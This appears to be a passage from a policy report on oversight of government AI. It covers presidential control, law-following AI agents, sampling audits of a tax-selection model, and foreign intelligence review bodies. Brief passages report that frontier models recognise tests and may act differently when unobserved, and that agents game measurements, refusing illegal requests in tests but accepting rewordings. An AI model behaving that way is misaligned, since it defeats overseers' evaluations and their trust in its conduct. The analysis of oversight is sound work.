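Overseers also depend on suppliers for technical facts. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel 2025), a review of Deeks's book, repeats the book's warning that companies may be careless or untruthful about their training data, overstate their systems' reliability, or refuse to share their algorithms. The Air Force has already told GAO that it knows too little about its suppliers' models. The America First Policy Institute worries that the government may not learn about powerful models that companies have not released. Frontier models also often recognise tests, and *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe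 and Ramakrishnan 2025) asks how anyone can be sure that an agent will obey the law as closely when nobody is watching as when somebody is.

*Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos 2026) reports that Deeks's main remedy is a statute, modelled on the rules for covert action, that would require the president to approve high-risk uses of AI personally. Patel doubts that the model fits. The covert action rules suit separate operations that someone can approve and report, but an AI system that supports a battlefield command may run continuously. Congress would have to define which of the system's outputs count as reportable events. The dispute over the FBI's filter tool shows how much can depend on such a definition.

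### A president's preferences in every office

Deeks is mostly concerned with what overseers can't see. In the lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Rozenshtein added that AI could give the president much closer control of the officials whom overseers rely on. Nobody can personally supervise nearly three million federal employees. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and nothing would happen. Civil servants can delay, misread an instruction, or not know what the president wants.

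Rozenshtein thinks AI could remove that limit through a "cognitive proxy", a model trained on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts until it predicts his views well. Agencies could then check every memo and recommendation against it. The president would in effect have an opinion on thousands of questions he had never thought about, such as a rule on wetland permits. His staff could correct the model by checking a few of its answers with him.

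Rozenshtein sees an early sign in how DOGE, the cost-cutting team, treated federal employees in 2025. It used an AI model from Meta to sort replies to an email offering staff a deferred resignation. It later asked employees to list what they had done that week, and used AI to assess whether their work was critical. He argues that the same technology could search government messages for disloyalty. Overseers would be vulnerable, because a tester who writes a critical memo, or a lawyer who asks a colleague whether a programme is legal, usually does so on a government system.

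Supporters of presidential control might welcome AI that makes every office follow the elected president. Rozenshtein replies that the friction they complain about, including expert dissent, may be what protects the country from tyranny. AI could also weaken the accountability that supporters say presidential control provides. If a model made a decision by predicting what the president wanted, and he never saw it, he could deny responsibility, and no other official would have made the decision either.

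In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, expects the larger change to come from information moving up to the president. The paper describes a hypothetical model in the Oval Office with a separate agent for each department or task, drawing on classified and public data. Executive rules on AI would do little to limit the president's own use of it, but a model like this might leave better evidence than a conversation with an adviser. Its prompts and outputs may count as presidential records, and Congress could make its funding conditional on preserving them. A president could still claim executive privilege, so investigators might have to wait years to read them.

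Speed also makes oversight harder. Rozenshtein describes an imaginary cyberattack on the electrical grid at 3:47 in the morning. An American system detects it within 30 milliseconds, chooses a counterattack in under a second, and has disrupted the attacker's military networks three minutes later. An officer hears about it at 3:51 and the president at breakfast. No reviewer could intervene in that time, so reviewers could only have examined the system's rules and tested it before anyone switched it on.

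### Staff who might refuse

President Nixon's White House kept an "enemies list" of his opponents. The leaders of the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) declined to use it to choose whom to audit, according to Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026). Nixon could have dismissed them, but they thought they had a duty of their own to follow the law, and the IRS had a strong tradition of independence.

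O'Keefe argues that human staff are one of the main checks on the executive because they have their own values, must obey the law, and lack many of the president's legal protections. An AI system would not worry about prosecution or its reputation unless someone designed it to act as if it did. One bad employee can also do only limited harm, whereas one AI system might eventually do the work of a whole department. O'Keefe proposes congressional approval of AI systems partly because of this concern.

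*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) gives the example of a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner could sue the warden personally. If an AI system running the prison did the same thing, the prisoner could not sue it, because the statute that allows such suits applies only to a "person". In some states, the prisoner could not sue the state either. Replacing the warden with an AI system would therefore remove the deterrent of a personal lawsuit.

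Some experimental evidence suggests that machines are more obedient than people. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which machine agents were much more likely than human delegates to carry out fully unethical instructions. People also asked for more dishonesty when they could give the machine a general goal instead of spelling out each action. This is only indirect evidence about government, where employees swear an oath and can go to prison.

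Human employees are also an unreliable check, as the CIA's interrogations and the FBI's exigent letters show. Many follow bad orders, and a few refuse lawful ones because they dislike the policy. But a president planning something illegal has to worry that a few employees might refuse or disclose the plan. An obedient AI system would greatly reduce that worry.

### What software makes easier to check

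Software can make oversight easier because it can record every input, output, instruction and version change, while officials often write down their reasons late or not at all.

Reviewers can also rerun a model's decisions. An inspector general's staff could run 10,000 old cases twice, changing only the person's political party, and compare the results. They can't test an official this way, because the official can't forget the first answer and decide the case again as if the person belonged to another party. The staff would need the exact version of the model the agency used, along with its instructions and data. If the Pentagon adopts new models within 30 days of their release, someone would have to preserve the old ones.

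*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that checking work generally takes less effort than producing it, and that once someone has designed an audit, agencies can run it automatically on many systems. Courts could rely on the auditors, and outsiders could test whether the audits predicted what happened.

Rozenshtein doubts that AI is harder to understand than people are. He told Deeks that a lawyer can train an employee as much as she likes and still not know what he is thinking, and that people give false reasons for their decisions without realising it. Deeks answered that Congress can call the Treasury secretary to testify and keep asking questions until the story makes sense, while a model's explanation may be plausible but made up. Both are partly right, because a reviewer shouldn't trust a model's account of its own reasons but can still compare its inputs and outputs,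 and no comparable record exists for most human decisions.

These advantages depend on who controls the records. An agency can decide not to log something, as the FBI did with its filter, or can refuse auditors an account. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) raises the problem that a later government inherits the checks and can study them from the inside. If a check flags any office that investigates more than 5 per cent of one group, officials who know this can stay at 4 per cent. Auditors could change their tests often and keep some secret from the agency, but only if they were independent enough to do so.

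### A million decisions a month

A sampling calculation shows what automated checking can and can't do. Suppose a tax agency's model decides each month which of a million taxpayers to investigate. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan worry about this kind of system because it could single out a president's opponents without leaving any record of a conscious decision to do so. The agency's inspector general has staff who can read 400 of the decisions each month, chosen at random. For simplicity, assume they recognise every violation they read.

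Suppose that a software fault makes a model break the rules in 1 per cent of a million monthly cases, or 10,000 a month, and that oversight staff check 400 records at random. The chance that all 400 are clean is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.018, so the staff have a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. Small samples also exposed the FBI's faulty surveillance applications, because nearly all of them contained errors.

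Now suppose the model works properly, except that someone has made it single out 50 people for their politics, so that only 0.005 per cent of its decisions are violations. The staff would have about a 2 per cent chance of finding at least one violation in a sample of 400 records (1 − 0.99995⁴⁰⁰). If the agency singled out 50 new people every month, the staff would have about a 21 per cent chance of finding at least one over a year of monthly samples. To have a 95 per cent chance in a single month, they would have to read about 58,000 records.

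An automated check could examine all million decisions. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of real violations and wrongly flags 2 per cent of proper decisions:

- Real violations flagged: 0.80 × 50 = 40
- False alarms: 0.02 × 999,950 = about 20,000
- Share of flags that are real: 40 ÷ 20,039 = about 0.2 per cent, or one in 500

The check has flagged most of the victims, but a person still has to pick them out from the other flagged cases. At ten minutes a flag, that would take about 3,340 hours a month, or 21 people working full time, and the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had three people.

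The check would still help a small team. Reading 400 flagged cases instead of 400 random ones would raise its chance of finding at least one real violation from 2 per cent to about 55 per cent. But one wrongly chosen taxpayer looks like a mistake, so the team would need to find several before suspecting that the choices were deliberate.

Reducing false alarms would help much more than catching every violation. A check that identified all 50 victims but had the same false-alarm rate would still produce about 20,000 flags. Cutting that rate from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent would leave about 1,040 flags, which one person could read in a month. Even the original check works well against the software fault, because 8,000 of the 27,800 decisions it would flag, or 29 per cent, would be real violations.

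A tip improves the results far more than better software does. Suppose an employee tells the inspector general that the 50 people all gave money to the same campaign group, which has 2,000 donors among the million taxpayers. Running the original check on only those donors would produce 40 correct flags and about 39 false ones. One person could review them all in two days.

| Method, when 50 people are singled out | Records staff must read | Real cases expected among them |
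|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 400 | 0.02 |
| Random sample with a 95 per cent chance of finding one | About 58,000 | About 3 |
| Automated check of every decision | About 20,000 | 40 |
| Automated check of the 2,000 donors named in a tip | 79 | 40 |

The employees who might give such a tip are also the ones AI is most likely to replace. An agency that automates the choice of whom to investigate therefore needs to protect the people who remain, including engineers and the supplier's staff, and give them a safe way to reach the inspector general.

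The example also understates the reviewers' difficulty by assuming that they can recognise a violation from one record. Many taxpayers have made some mistake, so each of the 50 files might contain a good reason to investigate. The abuse would then show up only in a comparison. If the model normally investigates 1 per cent of taxpayers, it should pick about 20 of the 2,000 donors, and with the extra 50 it would pick about 70. That is far too many to be chance, but the reviewers could detect the excess only if they had a list of the donors and the agency's decisions not to investigate other taxpayers.

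Reviewers might do better to look for the instruction to single out certain people, which could be in a prompt, a list of names or an extra column of data. A reviewer with full access to the system's settings and change history might find it in an afternoon, without sampling anything. This would be much harder if someone had built the bias into the model's training, particularly if a supplier did the training. An inspector general with a few technically skilled staff and complete access would therefore probably achieve more than a large team reading samples that the agency had chosen.

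### Systems that refuse unlawful orders

Even a good audit finds an abuse only after it has happened. *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, proposes preventing some abuses by building AI agents that refuse to break the law. It contrasts these with "AI henchmen", which would break the law whenever this served the person in charge and the risk of getting caught was low. A law-following agent would still be loyal to its user, but only within the law. Such an agent at the tax agency would refuse to investigate the 50 people, much as the IRS's leaders did under Nixon.

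Lawyers used to assume that programmers would have to translate statutes into code, which is difficult. Deeks describes an experiment by Lisa Shay and colleagues, who divided 52 programmers into three groups and gave them real driving data and a speed limit to enforce. One group followed the letter of the law, one its intent, and one a detailed specification. The groups issued very different numbers of tickets to the same drivers because they had to decide questions such as whether three seconds of speeding counted. Current models can read a statute directly, which avoids the translation but leaves many of those choices to the model.

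The proposal has an advantage over limits a company chooses, such as Anthropic's two restrictions on Claude. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* observes that law, unlike morality, comes from a small set of recognised sources and has established ways to settle disputes about it. Since the Pentagon demanded "any lawful use", it could not in principle object to a model that refused only unlawful uses.

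O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress should pay for an agency's AI agents only if the agency first proves, by a method Congress specifies, that the agents follow the law. They would apply this requirement to the government's most coercive domestic powers, such as surveillance, prosecution and prisons, but not to harmless tasks such as writing leaflets for national parks.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model will obey. Current training methods often fail, and *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that AI agents tend to find shortcuts that satisfy a measurement without achieving its purpose. A model might learn to refuse the illegal requests that appear in tests but still accept the same requests in different words.

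The law also leaves gaps. According to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), some acts are harmless when one person does them but harmful when AI does them at great speed and scale. For example, an officer may lawfully read one person's public posts, and a system that reads everyone's might also break no law, yet still be surveillance that people would want to stop. Many laws also depend on intent, which is hard to apply to a machine. O'Keefe's later proposal for congressional approval is partly meant to deal with such gaps.

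The hardest question for executive agencies is whose reading of the law the system should follow. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having it predict what a court would decide, but many rules that bind the executive never reach a court. The president can issue interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Office of Legal Counsel. A system that followed the office's opinions after 2001 would have treated the CIA's harsh interrogation methods as lawful. A system that relied on its own judgement might have refused to, but it might also reach strange conclusions in other cases. A president could also argue that Congress had let software overrule him.

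One risk of copying the same legal interpretation into every agent is that a single district judge could change how all of them behave. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore suggest that panels of judges, chosen at random from around the country, hear these disputes first. They also take seriously the objection that requiring proof of lawfulness before deployment would slow the government down.

If an AI system can refuse an order, it could perhaps report one too. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether government AI could automatically alert Congress to apparent abuses, which would make up for some of the whistleblowers lost when AI takes over employees' work. An agency is unlikely to want such a system, so Congress would probably have to require one. The system would also have to be far more accurate than the tax agency's check, which would send Congress about 20,000 mistaken reports a month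 if used this way.

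## What other countries' review bodies show

Several democracies have officials who can block an intelligence operation after a minister has approved it. American inspectors general and the privacy board have never had that power. If poor design explains the weakness of American internal oversight, these countries should get better results.

### Inside the executive or beside it

The Netherlands divides oversight of its intelligence services between two bodies. The TIB, a committee of two experienced judges and a technical expert, decides whether a minister lawfully approved the use of an intrusive power, such as hacking, before the services use it. The CTIVD checks what the services do during and after an operation, and handles complaints. Canada has a similar split between its Intelligence Commissioner, who approves some operations in advance, and the National Security and Intelligence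 Review Agency (NSIRA), which reviews intelligence activities. Britain gives both jobs to one office, IPCO, led by the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge. Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security reviews operations but does not approve them in advance.

| Body | Who appoints | Grounds for dismissal | Access | Power to stop an operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIB (Netherlands) | Government, from parliament's nominees | Listed in statute | The request, and answers to its questions | Yes, before it starts |
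| CTIVD (Netherlands) | Government, from parliament's nominees | Listed in statute | The services' own files | In some cases, including complaints |
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner (Britain) | Prime Minister, on the recommendation of senior judges and the justice minister | A vote of both Houses, with narrow exceptions | Can compel documents | Yes, for most warrants |
| Inspector-General (Australia) | Government, after consulting the opposition leader | Misbehaviour or incapacity | Can compel documents and testimony | No |
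| NSIRA (Canada) | Cabinet, after consulting other parties | For cause | Everything except cabinet secrets | No |
| Intelligence Commissioner (Canada) | Cabinet; usually a retired judge | For cause | The minister's file | Yes, for listed operations |

The Australian Inspector-General most resembles an American inspector general. The others are more independent of the ministers they check, but they still depend on the executive for money. The Dutch prime minister's ministry funds the TIB and shares a building with it. The Home Secretary, who signs many British warrants, sets IPCO's budget. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records a budget cut of about 4 per cent for 2025/26, while demand for IPCO's work kept growing. The commissioner warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections.

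### Refusing operations in advance

In 2025 the Dutch intelligence services asked to use intrusive powers 4,615 times. A minister had approved every request, but the TIB, a review body, refused 206 of them (4.5 per cent). Nearly 70 per cent of the refused requests were approved after the services revised them, sometimes by agreeing to use the power on fewer people, and about 60 were never approved.

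Some refusals were due only to careless paperwork. The TIB thought more than a quarter of the civilian service's refusals and about 15 per cent of the military service's were avoidable, and it partly blamed the civilian service's cuts to its own legal checks. But more than half of all refusals involved an intrusion that the TIB found disproportionate or that the services had not shown to be proportionate. The services often wanted to spy on people or companies who posed no threat but might hold information about someone who did. The TIB allowed this in some cases, though much less often than the services wanted.

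In one case, the military service asked to hack a target without describing the technical risks. The TIB refused because it knew of some risks that the service could have described, and it thought the minister could not have made an informed decision without knowing about them. A reviewer of AI systems with the same power could refuse to approve a model whose developers had not disclosed its known faults.

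These refusals are much better evidence of constraint than anything in the public record of American inspectors general, because they came before the harm and overrode a minister. The TIB also resembles the Director of Adjudication that Katyal proposed.

Advance approval also seems to be quick. The TIB had 17 staff and a budget of €2.15 million, yet it handled about 96 per cent of requests within a week of the minister's approval. In an emergency, a minister can approve an operation orally and let it start immediately, as happened with 2.9 per cent of requests. If the TIB later finds the approval unlawful, the service must destroy what it collected. The TIB's speed weakens Hegseth's claim that checks take too much time, although judging a new AI model would take longer than judging a request to tap one phone.

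The TIB has had less effect on whole programmes. It has warned for two years that the services' interception of internet cables collects far too much data for the little useful intelligence it has produced. The TIB weighs these poor results each time a permission comes up for renewal. In 2025 the services nonetheless intercepted at more points, collected more data and assigned more staff to the programme.

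### Thirteen refusals in Britain

A British minister's warrant normally also needs approval from a Judicial Commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge. This is known as the double lock. In 2024 the commissioners considered more than 7,000 warrants and similar requests and refused 13. They asked for more information in 93 cases and then approved most of those requests, some after revision.

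The Dutch refusal rate is more than 20 times the British rate, but this doesn't show that Dutch reviewers are stricter. The two countries count different things, and the Dutch count includes renewals every three months. British judges also apply the standard a court would use to review a minister's decision, which gives the minister more discretion. A low refusal rate may mean that officials prepare their requests carefully because they expect a judge to read them, or that judges usually defer.

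Advance approval can also make a disputed power harder to challenge in public, because the judges work in secret. In November 2026 a British tribunal confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a secret notice about its encrypted iCloud service (Keenan and Basri, 2026, *The Ticker Tape*). Such a notice requires a company to stay technically able to comply with later warrants. The law requires a Judicial Commissioner to approve it, so one presumably did. The public learned about the notice from The Washington Post. Apple, not the commissioner, brought the case in which the tribunal confirmed it.

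### When the agency misleads the reviewer

A judge who approves a warrant mostly sees what the agency chooses to include. Britain's most serious recent failure of review concerned Agent X, an MI5 informant. MI5 has a policy of neither confirming nor denying who its agents are, but one of its officers broke it when talking to a BBC journalist. MI5 then told the courts that it had kept to the policy. *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026), from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), reports that MI5 twice gave IPCO the same false assurance, although its own file contained evidence that should have prompted questions. The BBC exposed the falsehood.

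IPCO inspected MI5's handling of the agent in 2022, found significant failings and demanded changes, which MI5 made. The inspection improved how MI5 ran its informants but did not uncover the false account.

Ministers can withhold documents as well. In 2023 IPCO's inspectors asked the Foreign Office for documents that officials had cited when seeking approval for activities abroad. The Foreign Secretary refused on 3 July 2024, the day before a general election. It was the first time any authority had refused the commissioner a document. After the election the commissioner asked the new Foreign Secretary to reconsider and made a formal legal demand, and he received the papers in September. The legal power and the change of minister probably both helped.

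IPCO can also press an agency for years without getting a problem fixed. In 2023 it asked MI5 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, to audit their portable storage devices, and both were missing a considerable number. In October 2026 IPCO disclosed that GCHQ was missing thousands and complained about how long GCHQ had taken to investigate (Martin 2026, *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices*). GCHQ blamed poor record-keeping and said it had acted on all the recommendations.

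### Changing the rules after a finding

Governments that dislike a reviewer's decisions can change the law the reviewer applies. The TIB (2025) reminded parliament in a letter that both Dutch intelligence services had called the 2017 intelligence law an obstacle before parliament passed a temporary law on cyber threats and bulk data. The temporary law, which took effect in July 2024, ended the TIB's advance approval for some powers, in places replacing it with binding checks by the CTIVD during and after an operation. It also let ministers appeal against the TIB's refusals.

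The law also relaxed the rules on keeping bulk data. In 2022 the CTIVD's complaints department had upheld a complaint from Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, and ordered the services to destroy five bulk datasets they had kept too long. Under the temporary law, ministers can extend how long the services keep such data, subject to a binding check by the CTIVD.

So far the services have made little use of the law, which covered 70 of the requests the TIB reviewed in 2025. The TIB refused three, and the defence minister appealed one refusal. In May 2025 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, overturned it because the TIB had misunderstood the scope of the operation. That is a good argument for allowing appeals, since reviewers make mistakes too. But the TIB says it now has to write much longer decisions, and that this has slowed some operations.

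Britain dropped a rule after its reviewer, IPCO, found that agencies had breached it. Under a 2018 code, agencies were not supposed to invite phone and internet companies to hand over communications data voluntarily under exemptions from data protection law. IPCO concluded that MI5 and GCHQ had made such arrangements without regard to the code. It also accepted that the rule was nearly unworkable, since an agency often can't know in advance which data it covers. In June 2025 the government removed the rule from the new code instead of ending the practice, which may have been sensible.

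### What the reviewers have published on AI

The TIB's report for 2025 does not discuss AI, perhaps because the TIB decides whether the services may collect data, and intelligence agencies probably use AI mostly on data they already hold. A committee can approve a lawful phone tap without knowing that a model will later use the recordings to rank thousands of people by how suspicious they seem. The TIB and the CTIVD want a single overseer that would follow an operation from the request to the final use of the data and could make binding decisions at every stage. The government seems to have agreed to a single body, but the new law isn't due until the summer of 2028.

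Inspectors from the UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) cover the use of data. In 2025 the office published its "Scope of Interest" in AI, which includes tools that help officials write warrant applications, analyse what a warrant produced, or decide what to share and what to delete. It also covers AI features inside ordinary commercial software. IPCO is most concerned about AI that makes an intrusion larger, faster or deeper. Independent technical experts advise the commissioner and join some inspections, including at GCHQ and MI5.

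IPCO has also disagreed with the government about training data. The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* created lighter rules for large datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. Once a judge approves a category of such data, an agency can add datasets to it without new approval. The Home Office's draft code suggested that using data to build and test machine learning models could be a reason to apply the lighter rules. IPCO replied that the purpose matters, but that training a model might be a reason against applying them, depending on what the model is for. A judge can enforce that view when an agency asks for approval of a category.

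GCHQ recently had the kind of fault that approving individual warrants would probably miss. It was using communications data to find unknown suspects, but the method became unreliable because one internet application worked in an unusual way. Some innocent people came under suspicion of terrorism, and officers made five stops at ports or airports, copying people's devices and taking their biometric data. IPCO accepted that GCHQ could not have foreseen the fault. Nothing public suggests that the method used AI, but a model that picks out suspects could fail in the same way.

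The public still knows very little about how security agencies use AI. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes that British agencies probably use AI to analyse sentiment, map relationships and identify targets, almost entirely in secret. The campaign group had to rely partly on assumptions drawn from other countries. According to The Canadian Press, Canada's NSIRA told ministers in January 2026 that it was reviewing how the country's security agencies use and govern AI.

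### Canada's rules for automated decisions

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is an executive rule for civilian agencies that predates its American counterpart. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that sets rules for departments, issued it in 2019. It covers software that makes administrative decisions about people or helps officials make them, whether or not the software uses AI.

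A department must first complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system, its data and the decision. Riskier answers add points, and strong safeguards can reduce the total. The score puts the system at one of four levels. At Level I the effects are slight and easy to reverse, and at Level IV they are severe and permanent. The level then determines the safeguards:

- From Level II, an expert must review the system, and the department must publish the review or a summary. Level IV requires at least two experts, who may work for other government bodies or universities.
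- At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision.
- At every level, the department must publish the assessment, tell people that it uses automation, explain decisions and offer a way to challenge them.

The immigration department, for example, gave a Level II rating to a tool that sorts visitor visa applications. Anyone can read the assessment and dispute the answers behind that rating, which is more than a brief waiver summary under the American civilian rules allows.

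Compliance with Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making looks patchy. In 2021 The Globe and Mail reported that the Department of National Defence had used AI hiring tools without completing an algorithmic impact assessment. In April 2024 researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University published a list of 303 government uses of AI, when departments had published fewer than two dozen assessments. That gap overstates noncompliance, because many of the 303 uses made no decisions about individuals or dated from before the directive took effect, and so did not need an assessment. But departments decide for themselves whether the directive applies, and no independent body checks each decision. The directive also exempts national security systems, so it would not cover models used by Canada's intelligence agencies.

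### Limits of the comparison

The governments of Britain, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands normally depend on a majority in parliament, so they can often legislate for weaker oversight, as the Dutch and British changes show. In 2012 Canada's government used a budget bill to abolish the inspector general who checked its security service. An American president would need Congress's help to abolish such an office, but can dismiss most overseers without it.

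Congress probably could not copy the TIB exactly. An official who can veto operations exercises executive power, so after *Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss that official at will. Judges could hold the veto instead, as judges on the surveillance court already do for some kinds of surveillance. The Netherlands and Britain also answer to the European Court of Human Rights, whose surveillance rulings have shaped their oversight, while no outside court plays that role for the United States.

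Parliament doesn't always give the reviewers strong support either. In December 2025 Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members come from both Houses, complained of the "long-standing inadequacy" of its governance, resources and remit (ISC 2025).

These bodies also mostly oversee intelligence collection, so their records provide very little evidence about whether a reviewer could restrain commanders who use AI to choose targets in a war. And no recent leader in these four countries has tried to remove overseers on the scale that Trump has, so the overseers' legal protections have not been tested in the same way.
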